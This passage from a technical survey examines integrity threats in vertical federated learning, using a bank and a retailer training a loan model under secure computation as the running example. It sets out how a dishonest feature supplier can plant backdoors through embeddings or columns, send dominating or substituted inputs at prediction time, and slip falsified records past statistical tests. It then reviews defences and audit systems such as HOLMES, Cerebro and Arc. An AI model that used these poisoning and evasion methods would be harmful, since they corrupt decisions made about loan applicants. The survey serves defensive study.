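In the Visa system, Jin and colleagues secret-share only the joint part of the model, while the companies run their local models on plain data. They rely on passive security with at most one corrupt server out of three, and assume that the companies follow the protocol and that the records are already matched.

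In the simpler version of their system, the companies train their local models in advance and then keep them fixed. Each company computes its embeddings once and shares them among the servers, which train the joint model without contacting the companies again. A retailer that does not run a server can submit false data only once. It receives no residuals to alter and no gradients from which to recover labels.

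The other version also trains the local models. At every step, each company submits its embeddings and a set of derivatives, which describe how the embeddings respond to changes in one layer of its local model. The servers compute each customer's gradient for the joint model and all the local layers as a single vector. If the vector's norm exceeds a set limit, they scale the whole vector down. They then add noise to protect privacy, update the joint model and return each company's part of the result.

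The protocol does not check the derivatives, so a dishonest retailer can use the scaling to exclude customers. Suppose the maximum length is 1, and a customer's gradient has a length of 0.6 for the joint model and 0.3 for the retailer's layer. The total length is about 0.67, so the servers do not scale it. If the retailer submits derivatives 1,000 times too large, its part grows to 300 and the servers divide everything by about 300. The joint model's part shrinks to 0.002, which leaves the customer with almost no effect on the joint model's training.

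The table compares the designs when a retailer departs from the protocol but does not run one of Jin and colleagues' servers. In every design, the retailer can also submit false columns or embeddings computed from them.

| Design | Assumed behaviour | What else the retailer can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues, logistic regression | All three participants follow the protocol and do not collude | The matching codes and both companies' residuals |
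| Encrypted protocol in Liu, Zou and colleagues, neural networks | Third party decrypts honestly | Its outputs and its own copy of the residuals |
| Song and colleagues, decision trees | Both companies follow the protocol, trusted supplier of random numbers | Its answers at each node and its shares of the errors |
| Jin and colleagues, fixed local models | Servers and companies follow the protocol, at most one server is curious | Its embeddings, once |
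| Jin and colleagues, changing local models | The same | Its embeddings and derivatives, at every step |

If Jin and colleagues' version with fixed local models used actively secure building blocks to deal with cheating servers, the retailer could falsify only its embeddings. That makes this version the best of these designs for integrity, but it needs good local models from the start. Jin and colleagues' experiments used image networks trained on large public collections of photographs, and a retailer is unlikely to find a public equivalent for purchase histories. It would have to train its local model itself, on data the bank cannot see, and a feature holder can plant a backdoor through its embeddings alone.

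## Backdoors planted by an organisation that supplies only features

A retailer that trains its own local model chooses every number it sends to the bank. Researchers have mostly studied what such a party can do in neural networks where the label holder can read the embeddings it receives. Most known defences depend on reading these embeddings, which encryption prevents.

### What the retailer controls and what it cannot see

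At each training step, the retailer sends the bank an embedding, perhaps 100 numbers long, for every customer in the batch. The bank feeds the embeddings into the joint model and returns a separate gradient for each customer, whereas under the encrypted protocols the retailer could read only averages over a batch.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why supplying features puts an attacker in a good position. The bank needs the retailer's embeddings during training and again for every new applicant, so a retailer that planted a trigger can also activate it. The retailer can also put the trigger directly into the embedding. A trigger in the sales records has to look like purchases, but nobody knows what value a particular number in an embedding should have.

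The main obstacle is that the retailer can neither see nor change the labels. Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) add in *BadVFL* that a feature holder cannot change the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) because the label holder defines it. The retailer also knows nothing about the joint model beyond the gradients it receives.

### Finding the right rows

Most attacks work without changing the labels. The attacker looks for training rows that already belong to the class it wants the model to predict, the *target class*, and adds the trigger to them. The joint model then learns to associate the trigger with that class, and the attacker sends the trigger whenever it wants that prediction.

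Knowing one customer's label can be enough to find others with the same label. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that trains a loan model with an online shop. Suppose the shop knows one customer who repaid. If the joint model is a logistic regression, the gradient for a customer's embedding is $(P-y)\,w$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of repayment, $y$ is the label and $w$ holds the model's weights for the embedding. The factor $P-y$ is negative for customers who repaid and positive for those who defaulted. The gradients for other customers who repaid therefore point the same way as the known customer's, while the gradients for those who defaulted point the opposite way.

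With more layers, the gradient's direction also depends on the embedding. Xuan and colleagues remove this dependence by sending the known customer's embedding in place of a few others in each batch. They accept a row if its gradient is similar enough to the known customer's. Then they replace the accepted rows' columns with those of random customers and add the trigger, so that these rows have little in common except the trigger and the label. With 1% of the training rows poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on each of four datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. In the same tests, gradient replacement, which also works on encrypted residuals, succeeded 44% of the time on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

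VILLAIN, another attack from 2023, adds its trigger to the embedding. The trigger is a pattern of two positive values followed by two negative ones. If a customer's embedding begins with 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, a trigger of strength 0.5 changes them to 0.7, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.2.

Naseri and colleagues start from a small set of labelled examples and train a classifier that guesses the labels of all other rows from their embeddings. They then adjust the local model until rows of another class, once they carry the trigger, produce embeddings close to those of the target class. With two participants and CIFAR-10, this attack, called BadVFL, succeeded 85% of the time and reduced accuracy by 4%. (Xuan and colleagues gave their attack the same name. Here, BadVFL means the one by Naseri and colleagues.)

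### An attack that leaves training alone

A feature holder doesn't need to plant a backdoor during training if it can send false embeddings when the model is in use. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that follows the protocol throughout training but keeps a copy of its embeddings. After training, it groups them into clusters, uses one labelled example of each class to match clusters to classes, and calculates the centre of the cluster for the class it wants the model to predict. To favour an applicant, it sends that centre instead of the applicant's true embedding.

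The other feature holders' honest embeddings dilute the attacker's false one, so the attacker multiplies it by a factor slightly larger than the number of honest feature holders. The attacker also adds a little random noise, because identical embeddings would be easy to spot. With one dishonest feature holder among four, the attack succeeded 85% to 94% of the time on four image datasets. VILLAIN, BadVFL and a third attack with a trigger each succeeded less than 12% of the time in the same tests. With 32 feature holders, the attack still succeeded 54% of the time on one of the datasets.

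With a single feature holder, the attack's success rate was 100%, but this is weak evidence about the loan project. The label holder in these experiments had no columns of its own, so the false embedding was the joint model's entire input. In the loan project, the bank has the applicant's income and the size of the loan, so a false embedding would be only part of the input.

Liu, Lou and colleagues call this a backdoor attack, but the trained model is exactly what honest training would have produced. The attack compromises only the integrity of predictions, so inspecting the training data or the model would reveal nothing. Defences that act during training made little difference. For instance, the disguised labels described earlier lowered the attack's success rate on handwritten digits only from 94% to 86%.

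Liu, Lou and colleagues also designed a check for this attack. The label holder records the length of the longest embedding each feature holder sent during training, and rejects anything longer at prediction time. This cut the attack's success rate to below 7% on two datasets of simple pictures, but the rate was still 36% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, and 63% on CINIC-10, a larger one.

The attack relies on embeddings of the same class lying close together, but members of the same research group have since questioned how much embeddings reveal about labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that local models mostly extract features, which the joint model then connects with labels. They say this may make targeted backdoors harder to plant than people thought. In their tests, clustering recovered 86% of the labels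 of handwritten digits but only 19% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. The triggerless attack still worked on CIFAR-10 with only about 21% of the labels guessed correctly, because it needs just one usable cluster centre.

Their other argument is weaker than it looks. They gave the network a new task, telling odd digits from even ones, which has only two classes, like a loan model. They report that the clustering attack fell from 86% to 17%. But they rescaled the results so that guessing always scores 10%, and on that scale inferring every label correctly scores only 20%. A score of 17% means that the attack got 85% of the labels right, about as many as before.

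Their proposed defence doesn't depend on this comparison. Moving three layers of the network from the feature holder's local model to the label holder's side reduced the share of labels that clustering recovered on photographs of house numbers from 73% to 20.5%, without reducing the model's accuracy.

### Nine attacks under the same conditions

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own network, training settings and data. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test system, BVBench, and ran nine attacks in it under the same conditions. Earlier studies mostly cut pictures into pieces and gave one piece to each participant. BVBench includes CIFAR-10 for comparison, but its other five datasets have features that naturally come from different sources: satellite pictures, motion-sensor readings (KUHAR), heart recordings (PTB-XL), vehicle sensors, and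 photographs with descriptive text (NUS-WIDE).

Zhao and colleagues average the success rate over test rows from all classes, including rows that already belong to the target class. An attack with no effect therefore scores about one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% for ten classes and 50% for two. The table shows this baseline next to the results of five attacks.

| Dataset | No effect | BackSplitVFL | LMP | LFBA | BadVFL | VILLAIN |
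|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 88% | 92% | 26% | 15% | 10% |
| Satellite | 25% | 100% | 69% | 21% | 8% | 15% |
| KUHAR | 6% | 72% | 36% | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| PTB-XL | 20% | 99% | 58% | 78% | 20% | 26% |
| Vehicle | 33% | 88% | 96% | 95% | 37% | 41% |
| NUS-WIDE | 50% | 82% | 99.97% | 98% | 50% | 55% |

BadVFL and VILLAIN, two of the best-known attacks, did almost nothing. VILLAIN's 55% on NUS-WIDE looks respectable until one compares it with the 50% of an attack without effect. On KUHAR, VILLAIN lowered clean accuracy from 62.9% to 12.4% and still failed to plant its backdoor, so it only wrecked the model. (Clean accuracy here is a measure called macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.)

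BackSplitVFL and LMP were much more dangerous. Both put the trigger into the embedding and start from several known examples of the target class. BackSplitVFL reached a 100% success rate on the satellite pictures even though the attacker was one of sixteen participants, but clean accuracy fell by 9.5 points. LMP's backdoor worked almost every time on NUS-WIDE and did not reduce accuracy.

The attacks were also unreliable. One attack's success rate on the vehicle data fell from 100% to 0% within two passes through the training data, then returned to 100% two passes later. LFBA infers most of the labels it uses, and its success rate fell by more than 25% on some data when the quality of those labels fell by 20%. It failed on the satellite pictures even with the true labels.

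Nearly all the attacks worked best when the target class was the most common one. This makes the bank more vulnerable, because most borrowers repay and the retailer wants the model to predict "repaid".

In these experiments, several attacks with impressive published results failed under ordinary conditions, which suggests that earlier papers overstated the threat. The threat is still real, because at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on each of the realistic datasets.

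### What the retailer knows about the task

Zhao and colleagues have a more basic objection to this research. All nine attacks assume that the feature holder knows something about the task, such as a few rows of the target class, but the label holder is not obliged to tell it even the number of classes. They conclude that none of the attacks is feasible without such knowledge.

They add that an ignorant attacker would have to sort its rows into clusters, plant a different trigger for each, and try each trigger once the model is in use to see what it does. Existing attacks do this badly because multiple triggers interfere with each other. When BackSplitVFL planted one for every class of the satellite pictures, only the trigger for the most common class worked.

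Liu, Lou and colleagues assume instead that the participants agree on the purpose of the training and typically share a few examples beforehand. The loan project is closer to this case. A retailer that a bank approaches about predicting defaults knows what the model is for, and if it sells furniture on credit, it knows how some of the loans ended. The bank should therefore not rely on keeping the task secret, though secrecy may protect a label holder that buys columns from a data broker with many clients.

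### Defences that read the embeddings

The attacks that worked were also easy to see. Zhao and colleagues compared the largest number in each embedding with the largest numbers in the embeddings from training. If a share $q$ of the training embeddings had a smaller maximum, the new embedding gets the score

$$S=\min\bigl(1,\;2(1-q)\bigr)$$

An ordinary embedding with $q=0.5$ scores 1, and one that exceeds 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02. For effective attacks, this score separated tampered embeddings from clean ones almost perfectly. It did much worse for attacks with a success rate below 20%, which matter least.

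This seems to contradict the results of the length check, which let many false embeddings through. The main difference may be the threshold. Liu, Lou and colleagues rejected only embeddings longer than the longest one from training, and a single unusual customer can make that limit very high. According to Zhao and colleagues, BackSplitVFL keeps its embeddings below the maximum, but a limit at the 99th percentile would easily catch them. Such a limit would also flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest applicants. None of the attacks was built to evade this score, so an attacker who knows about it might do better.

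BVBench includes eight complete defences. Some are general precautions, such as scaling all embeddings to a standard size (*normalising*), randomly dropping parts of them so that the joint model can't rely on any one part, or adding noise to the gradients. Four were designed for vertical training and try to recognise or neutralise a backdoor. The table shows results for six of them on the vehicle data, averaged over all attacks. An attack without effect would score 33%. The last column shows accuracy on rows that carry a trigger.

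| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 74% | 36% |
| VFLMonitor | 63% | 29% | 32% |
| VFLIP | 22% | 34% | 21% |
| GBD | 81% | 38% | 32% |
| Noise in the gradients | 83% | 57% | 54% |
| Normalised embeddings | 85% | 74% | 43% |
| Dropped embeddings | 85% | 75% | 42% |

VFLMonitor, VFLIP and GBD, all designed for vertical training, stopped the attacks almost completely, but about two thirds or more of the predictions on attacked rows were still wrong. A bank that recognises a false embedding from a retailer can discard it, but only the retailer can compute the true one. To repair the embedding, the bank has to guess what an honest retailer would have sent.

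The outcome was better on NUS-WIDE, which, like the loan project, has only two classes. Adding noise to the gradients reduced the attack's success rate to 54%, close to what it would be if the attack had no effect. Accuracy was 72% on attacked rows and 76% on clean ones. But the same defence reduced clean accuracy on the heart recordings from 42% to 14%, and no defence did well on all five datasets.

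Another weakness of the four specialised defences is that each needs reference embeddings that the label holder knows to be clean. The bank has none, because every embedding of the retailer's columns comes from the retailer, which may have been poisoning them from the first day. Neural Cleanse, a well-known tool for finding backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, doesn't help much either. It looks for triggers in the input images, and Naseri and colleagues point out that the label holder could apply it only to the embeddings, where it is less sensitive.

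If the bank expels a retailer it suspects, it can no longer run the joint model, which needs the retailer's embeddings. The bank would be wise to keep a second model that uses only its own columns. It could use that model to assess flagged applicants, less accurately but without the risk of the retailer tampering with it.

### When nobody can read the embeddings

If the embeddings reach the bank encrypted, it cannot see that one of them is far too large. It also cannot compute their length under the additively homomorphic encryption described earlier, because that would require multiplying encrypted numbers by each other. Checking the embeddings also conflicts with customers' privacy, because the more the bank can learn from an embedding about whether the retailer is honest, the more it may also learn about what a customer buys.

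MPC leaves more room for defences, because the participants can agree in advance on any calculation for the servers to run on the shares. They could normalise embeddings or add noise to gradients, and the system by Jin and colleagues already adds noise for privacy. Defences that require judgement are harder to transfer. VFLMonitor, for example, has a setting that strongly affects both how many attacks it catches and how many honest rows it flags, and Zhao and colleagues say that a label holder has no practical way to tune it. It is also hard to choose tests for data that nobody can inspect.

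The participants can also run the entire training, including the local models, inside an actively secure MPC protocol. The retailer then secret-shares its columns once, and the servers compute the embeddings. The retailer can no longer make up an embedding, and it receives no gradients. This rules out BackSplitVFL and LMP, the two strongest attacks in BVBench, in their current form.

The retailer can still put a trigger into its columns. LFBA and the attack by Xuan and colleagues do this, and both succeeded at least 98% of the time on NUS-WIDE. Both use gradients to find rows of the target class, but there are other ways to find them. In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025), several colluding feature holders train their own models on their columns and a few known labels, then vote on which rows to poison. This attack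 infers labels without using information from the label holder, and its success rate on five image datasets was about 30% higher than that of two earlier gradient-based attacks.

The retailer in the loan project could do the same. It knows that some customers have paid for their furniture, so it could guess which others resemble them and add a gift card and a packet of seeds to the records of both groups before creating the shares. Lee and colleagues did not run their attack under MPC, but a correct protocol would reproduce the backdoor, as in the experiment with handwritten digits.

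### False features at prediction time

Even without a backdoor, the retailer has some power over each decision. Suppose the model is a logistic regression in which the bank's columns contribute between −4 and 4 to an applicant's score and the retailer's column has a weight of 0.2. If the retailer enters 100 for an applicant, it adds 20 to the score. The total is then at least 16, so the predicted probability of repayment exceeds 99.9999% whatever the bank's columns contain.

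Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, call such a value an *adversarial dominating input*. If $f$ is the model's output, $X_A^*$ the attacker's input and $X_B$ the other participant's, then $X_A^*$ is dominating if

$$\mathbb{V}_{X_B}\bigl(f(X_A^*,X_B)\bigr)\le\epsilon$$

With a dominating input, the model's output hardly varies when the other participant's data changes. Pang and colleagues prove that such inputs exist for logistic regression and for neural networks split between participants. In their experiments, an input counts as dominating if it produces the attacker's chosen prediction when combined with at least 95% of the other participant's test records.

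A simple range check would reject the 100, so Pang and colleagues also looked for dominating inputs that stay close to ordinary records. The attacker recruits a few customers who apply in the normal way, so it knows their values in the other participant's columns. It uses small differences between their results to estimate how to change its own columns. It doesn't need to see any intermediate values, so encrypting them doesn't prevent the attack.

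One of the datasets, which covers 30,000 credit card customers, is a good match for the loan project. The attacker holds 13 columns and the other participant holds 10. The attacker could turn 54% of its ordinary records into dominating ones, and it did equally well without recruited customers when it knew only the ranges of the other participant's columns. However, 25% of its records were dominating before it changed anything, and random values from the normal ranges were dominating 53% of the time. The attacker's power came mostly from the weight of its columns, and less from the method. The method mattered more on CIFAR-10, where it raised the share from under 3% to 91%.

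Given the 25% result, the bank should measure how often the retailer's ordinary records determine the prediction on their own before it uses a joint model. If they often do, the retailer has little need for an attack.

The retailer may also have a financial reason to dominate. Payment for each prediction often depends on how much each participant's data contributed to it, and a dominating input makes the other side's contribution look negligible.

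Pang and colleagues had little success with defences. A detector that sorts the outputs of the attacker's local model into groups was right 72% of the time on the credit card data, where guessing gives 50%. It needs labelled examples of attacks, and someone has to read the outputs, which conflicts with keeping them encrypted. Training the model on the usual manipulated inputs, each designed to change a single prediction, did not help.

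A joint search before launch was more useful. The participants try many inputs and exchange only one number indicating how much the other side's columns mattered. On the credit card data, this search found 235 dominating inputs in two hours. In a separate trial, Pang and colleagues retrained two image models on dominating inputs they had generated, and 64% of these inputs stopped dominating in one model and 94% in the other. They warn that retraining shifts influence to the other participant, which might abuse it later. In the loan project, this shift would be an advantage because the bank has no reason to deceive its own model.

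All these measures look for unusual values or unusual influence, but the retailer can submit a thriftier customer's real purchase record in place of the applicant's. This is the triggerless attack carried out with columns instead of embeddings, and it also works under MPC because every number is genuine and within its normal range. Requiring the retailer to commit to every customer's record at the start of each month would make the attack harder, because the retailer would have to choose which customers to favour before learning who had applied for a loan.

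## Checking training data that nobody may look at

Under MPC or encryption, the bank can't look through the retailer's purchase records. Instead, the servers can run agreed checks on the shares, or the retailer can give a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

### Ranges and formats

The simplest check is a range check, which rejects impossible values, such as an age below 0 or above 120. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and describes range checks as the only previous technique against malicious inputs.

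To show that a hidden age *x* is between 0 and 120, the retailer shows that neither *x* nor 120 − *x* is negative. It supplies seven binary digits for each number, also in hidden form, which is enough for any value from 0 to 127. If *x* is 130, then 120 − *x* is −10, which wraps around at the modulus to a huge number that does not fit into seven digits.

The retailer must also show that each digit *d* is 0 or 1, which is true only if *d*(*d* − 1) = 0. In the decision-tree system described earlier, a company could enter 5 for a leaf. The same test would reject that value, because 5 × 4 is 20, not 0.

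Chang and colleagues measured how long the checks take for participants with 100,000 values each and a range of 256 possible values. With two participants, zero-knowledge proofs took 3.4 seconds and actively secure MPC took 35 seconds. With ten, the proofs took 31 seconds and MPC took 43 minutes. MPC is slower because it involves all ten participants in every multiplication, although each check concerns only one participant's data.

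Similar proofs can limit the length of a whole vector. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this for horizontal federated learning, where each participant proves that the length of its model update is below a limit. In the paper's tests, an earlier system took 161 seconds to make and check such proofs for 10,000 parameters, while training took 7.6 seconds. The paper's system is up to 164 times faster for the participant. It checks the update against a sample of random vectors, so an update slightly over the limit may pass, but one far over it almost certainly fails. A retailer could in principle prove the same thing about an embedding, and the bank could then enforce a length limit on embeddings it cannot read.

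A lie within the normal range, such as an invented gift card purchase, passes all these checks.

### Testing a hidden column

Statistical tests examine a column as a whole. Chang and colleagues built HOLMES to run standard tests on hidden data. Some check whether two datasets have the same mean or variance, and the chi-squared test compares a histogram with an expected one. Their main example is a group of banks that want to predict which customers will buy a financial product by phone. Before training, the banks want to know whether their customers' ages match the census and whether their calls last about equally long.

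1. Each bank loads its data into the MPC protocol and into a separate system for zero-knowledge proofs. It can't change the data afterwards.
2. The banks announce which tests they want. None of them can adjust its data to pass, because the data is already fixed.
3. A short check confirms that each bank loaded the same data into both systems.
4. Each bank computes the necessary statistics, such as the mean and variance of a column, on its own machine and proves that they are correct.
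5. If a test concerns several banks, the servers combine the hidden statistics under MPC and reveal only whether the test passed.

For call durations with means $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$, variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ calls, the last step checks whether

$$\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N_1+s_2^2/N_2}}\;\le\;T$$

The limit *T* is 1.645 for large datasets. The method is fast because only this small calculation has to run under MPC. The table shows the main computing resources used for two banks with 82,376 rows between them and 21 columns.

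| Check | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Ranges of all columns | 5.40 |
| Histogram of ages | 0.76 |
| Joint histogram of age, job, marital status and education | 22.3 |
| Mean, variance and test of call duration | 0.12 |
| Everything, including loading | 29.19 |

The joint histogram is the hardest part because it has 37,500 cells. The obvious method hides which cell a customer belongs to by updating every cell for every customer, which would take more than a day. HOLMES gives each cell a pseudo-random list of 200 values, each +1 or −1, and adds the list for each customer's cell to 200 running totals. If the final totals are close to those the expected histogram would produce, the histogram is probably close to the expected one too.

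Chang and colleagues also measured how much of the data could be falsified before the tests detected it. They drew 40,000 random numbers, split them into two halves, and changed the values in one half by 1, one value at a time. The chi-squared test detected the changes when they had altered about 5% of the values, the tests of the mean at about 10%, and the test of the variance at about 13%.

A backdoor needs far less than that. Suppose the bank and the retailer share 60,000 customers, 6,000 of whom have bought a gift card. The retailer's column has a 1 for these customers and a 0 for the rest, so its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.3$. If the retailer changes 100 entries from 0 to 1, the mean rises by 100/60,000, or 0.0017. By chance alone, the mean typically varies by $0.3/\sqrt{60{,}000}=0.0012$, the standard error. The change is therefore about 1.4 standard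 errors, and the column passes a test with a limit of 1.645, even if the bank knows that the true rate is 10%.

The retailer can hide the change better by also deleting the gift card from 100 other records. The column's mean, variance and histogram are then the same as before, so no test of this column alone can detect the change.

Failing a test is also weak evidence of fraud. An honest bank in a retirement town will fail a comparison with the national age distribution. Chang and colleagues leave the choice of tests to the participants and know of no systematic way to choose them. Each result also reveals one bit of information, so a curious participant can test whether another's mean is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until a test passes. Chang and colleagues suggest fixing a list of permitted tests or limiting their number.

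### Tying the test to the model

A test is of little use if the retailer can pass it with one table and train on another. Under MPC this problem is easy to avoid, because the servers can use the same shares for the test and the training. The problem is much harder to avoid if a company trains a model by itself and later has to show what data it used.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) studies this second case. A model's owner wants to show a regulator or customer that, for example, half the people in the training data were women. Two servers can check the proportion on secret shares of the data by exchanging about 0.01 gigabytes. To show that the model came from this data, they have to repeat the training on the shares, which took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of communication for three small models.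 These figures are for passive security.

Duddu and colleagues also tried to infer the proportion from the finished model. They trained 1,000 models on data with known proportions, then trained a classifier to predict the proportion from the weights in a model's first layer. This worked well for extreme proportions. But for models trained on census data in which about half the people were women, the classifier confirmed only 13% of truthful claims when set to accept at most 5% of false ones. An owner could also fool it by slightly changing the first layer. Training the classifier on models altered this way helped, but in some settings it still accepted about a third of the altered models.

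They recommend using the classifier first and the cryptographic check in doubtful cases. That makes sense for a regulator with many models to inspect. But the bank and the retailer have only one model, and if they train it under MPC, they have already done the part that takes the most computation.

### Columns that only make sense together

The hospitals in the readmission project all record the same facts, so they can compare their columns with each other. The bank has no purchase records to compare with the retailer's, and without the labels, the retailer's table doesn't show how an unusual purchase might affect the model. Neither company can judge the other's columns by itself, but the servers hold shares of both tables and can test whether the tables are consistent with each other.

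The most useful tests check whether related records in the two tables agree. If a customer bought a sofa with a loan from the bank, the date and amount of the bank's loan should match those of the retailer's sale. A customer's spending should also rarely exceed the income the bank has on record. Tests like these would show if the retailer had put its records in the wrong order or exported half its amounts in pence.

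The fast proofs in HOLMES don't cover such tests, because each proof concerns one participant's own data. To count the gift card buyers who repaid their loans, the servers have to multiply the retailer's entry by the bank's for every customer and add up the products, which takes 60,000 multiplications of secret numbers. This is still little computation compared with training, since a single pass of logistic regression over 20 columns needs at least forty times as many multiplications.

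A careful retailer can pass this test too. Suppose 90% of all customers repaid, including 5,400 of the 6,000 gift card buyers. The retailer moves 100 gift cards from randomly chosen buyers to customers it knows have repaid. The count rises by about 10, to 5,410, which is well within the chance variation of about 23.

The combination that serves as the trigger is easier to detect. Suppose 20 customers bought a gift card and a packet of seeds in the same week, and 18 of them repaid. If the retailer adds this combination to the records of 100 other customers who repaid, the data will show 118 of 120 apparent buyers repaying, where the bank would expect 108. A result that high would occur by chance in only about one in 3,000 tests. But the bank doesn't know which combination to test, and 1,000 products form 499,500 pairs. If every pair had 120 buyers, more than 150 pairs would show a result that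 high without any tampering.

A more basic difficulty is that no calculation on the two tables can show whether the recorded purchases took place. The bank wants the retailer's data because some purchases may predict repayment, so a combination of purchases whose buyers nearly always repay looks like a valuable discovery even if the records are false.

### Fixing the data and examining it later

People who design checks to run before training have to anticipate the attack, but an audit after training can start from a particular bad decision the model made, provided the retailer can't replace its false table with a clean one in the meantime.

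*Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes a training platform with such audits. Each participant publishes a signed commitment to its data before training. The servers then check under MPC that the data each participant enters matches its commitment, and they don't start training if it doesn't. In a later audit, an outside auditor uses MPC to check each participant's data against the same commitment and run an agreed *audit function* on it, without seeing the data.

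For a table with 27,000 rows and 23 columns, a participant needed 24 seconds to make and sign the commitment. Checking the commitment under MPC took about 2.2 hours with a method that combines all the entries into one check, and would have taken about 4.5 days without that method.

The audit function has to suit the attack. Zheng and colleagues discuss car makers that train a model to recognise road signs and later find a sign that it misreads. The audit function in this example would search each company's training images for ones that resemble the misread sign. If the companies write the function badly, the audit finds nothing.

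A retailer that fears an audit might claim to have lost its data. Cerebro treats a participant as malicious if it is offline during the audit or makes the computation fail, so losing the data has the same consequence as failing the check. The auditor runs a separate computation with each participant to identify who caused a failure. The auditor must follow the protocol and not collude with anyone.

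The participants would have to put this rule into their contract, along with how long everyone must keep the data. The rule can be unfair, because an honest retailer may lose its data in a fire or have to delete a record that a customer has a legal right to have removed. After a deletion, the table no longer matches the commitment. A commitment can verify a copy of the data but can't restore a lost one. It would therefore be sensible to deposit an encrypted backup with a third party at the start and to agree on how to handle deletions.

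### Receipts for training and prediction

Cerebro's audits examine one participant's data at a time, which is a serious limitation when a suspicious pattern links a purchase in one table to a repayment in the other. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system whose audits can use all the training data, the model and a particular prediction together.

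After training, Arc produces a *receipt* containing commitments to every dataset, to the model and to the random numbers used in training. The servers and the data owners sign it. At prediction time, the servers extend the receipt with commitments to the applicant's data and the result. Whoever received the prediction can later present the receipt and request an audit. The data owners and the holder of the model must then resubmit their data and the model, and Arc identifies anyone whose input doesn't match its commitment or who makes the audit fail.

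The check of an input against its commitment treats a table as a polynomial. If the entries are $x_1,\dots,x_d$, the polynomial is

$$g(z)=x_1z+x_2z^2+\dots+x_dz^d$$

The retailer commits to *g* before training. When it later enters its table as shares, the check runs as follows:

1. The retailer picks a random number $\omega$, commits to it, and enters it as shares.
2. The participants jointly draw a random number $\beta$.
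3. The servers compute $\rho=\omega+g(\beta)$ from the shares and reveal it. This is cheap because they only multiply shares by public numbers and add them.
4. The retailer proves that the committed polynomial and the committed $\omega$ also give $\rho$.

Suppose the retailer committed to the entries 3, 1 and 4 but now enters 3, 2 and 4. With arithmetic modulo 101, $\beta=5$ and $\omega=20$, the committed table gives 20 + 15 + 25 + 500 = 560, which is 55. The new table gives 585, which is 80. The retailer would have to prove that its commitments give 80, which it can't do. Two different tables of three entries give the same result for at most three values of $\beta$, and the real modulus has more than 70 digits, so cheating would almost certainly fail. The random $\omega$ prevents $\rho$ from revealing anything about the table.

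Lycklama and colleagues compared this check with two older methods. One recomputes a cryptographic hash of the data under MPC, and the other, based on Cerebro, commits to every number separately. The table shows how much time each adds to one epoch of training with three servers and passive security. Some of the longer times were extrapolated.

| Model | Training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by Cerebro's method |
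|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, census data | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Network for handwritten digits | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Network for CIFAR-10 | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT language model | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Commitments add so little overhead to training that there is little reason to train under MPC without them. The overhead is relatively larger for predictions, because making a receipt takes at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, though usually no more than seconds or a few minutes. Each receipt is only 720 bytes. A receipt doesn't show that the servers trained the model correctly unless they used an actively secure protocol.

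One of Arc's audit functions ranks an applicant's features by their influence on the prediction. If a borrower defaults and the audit shows that a gift card and a packet of seeds outweighed a low income, the bank knows which combination to examine. Other functions look for the training data responsible for a prediction. Someone has to become suspicious before the bank uses any of them, and a single default is not unusual, so the bank might have to audit a sample of its defaults routinely.

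The audit uses the same table as the training, including the false entries. To prove them false, an auditor must compare them with something outside the table, such as till receipts. An auditor who may inspect 500 of the 60,000 records at random has a 57% chance of finding at least one of the 100 false ones. If the ranking has already led the auditor to the trigger, only 120 records need checking, and 100 of them are false. The commitment guarantees that the inspected records are the ones used in training.

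### Proofs of training

An outsider who trusts none of the servers will not accept their signatures as evidence of correct training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a company that trains a model publishes commitments to the data and the final weights, and a zero-knowledge proof that gradient descent on this data produced these weights. The company must order the training examples using a public source of random numbers, so that it can't influence the model by choosing the order. It can later answer questions about the data or the model, with a new proof for each answer.

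Anyone can verify a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but making one is slow. In 2024, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At the highest precision, the models were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained ones. An audit cost as little as $0.42 when it estimated whether a recommendation system ranked an item lower than it should. It cost $8,456 to find out how the recommendations would change if the system were trained differently, because that required proofs of two complete training runs.

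A project that trains entirely under actively secure MPC gains little from these proofs, because it already has computation integrity. They are more useful where a company computes something alone, as the retailer does when it trains its local model, but they would require a lot of computation. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' tests, proofs for the small recommendation model took about 10 seconds per example at a precision that matched ordinary training. At that speed, one machine would need about a week per pass through 60,000 customers, although the retailer could divide the work among many machines.

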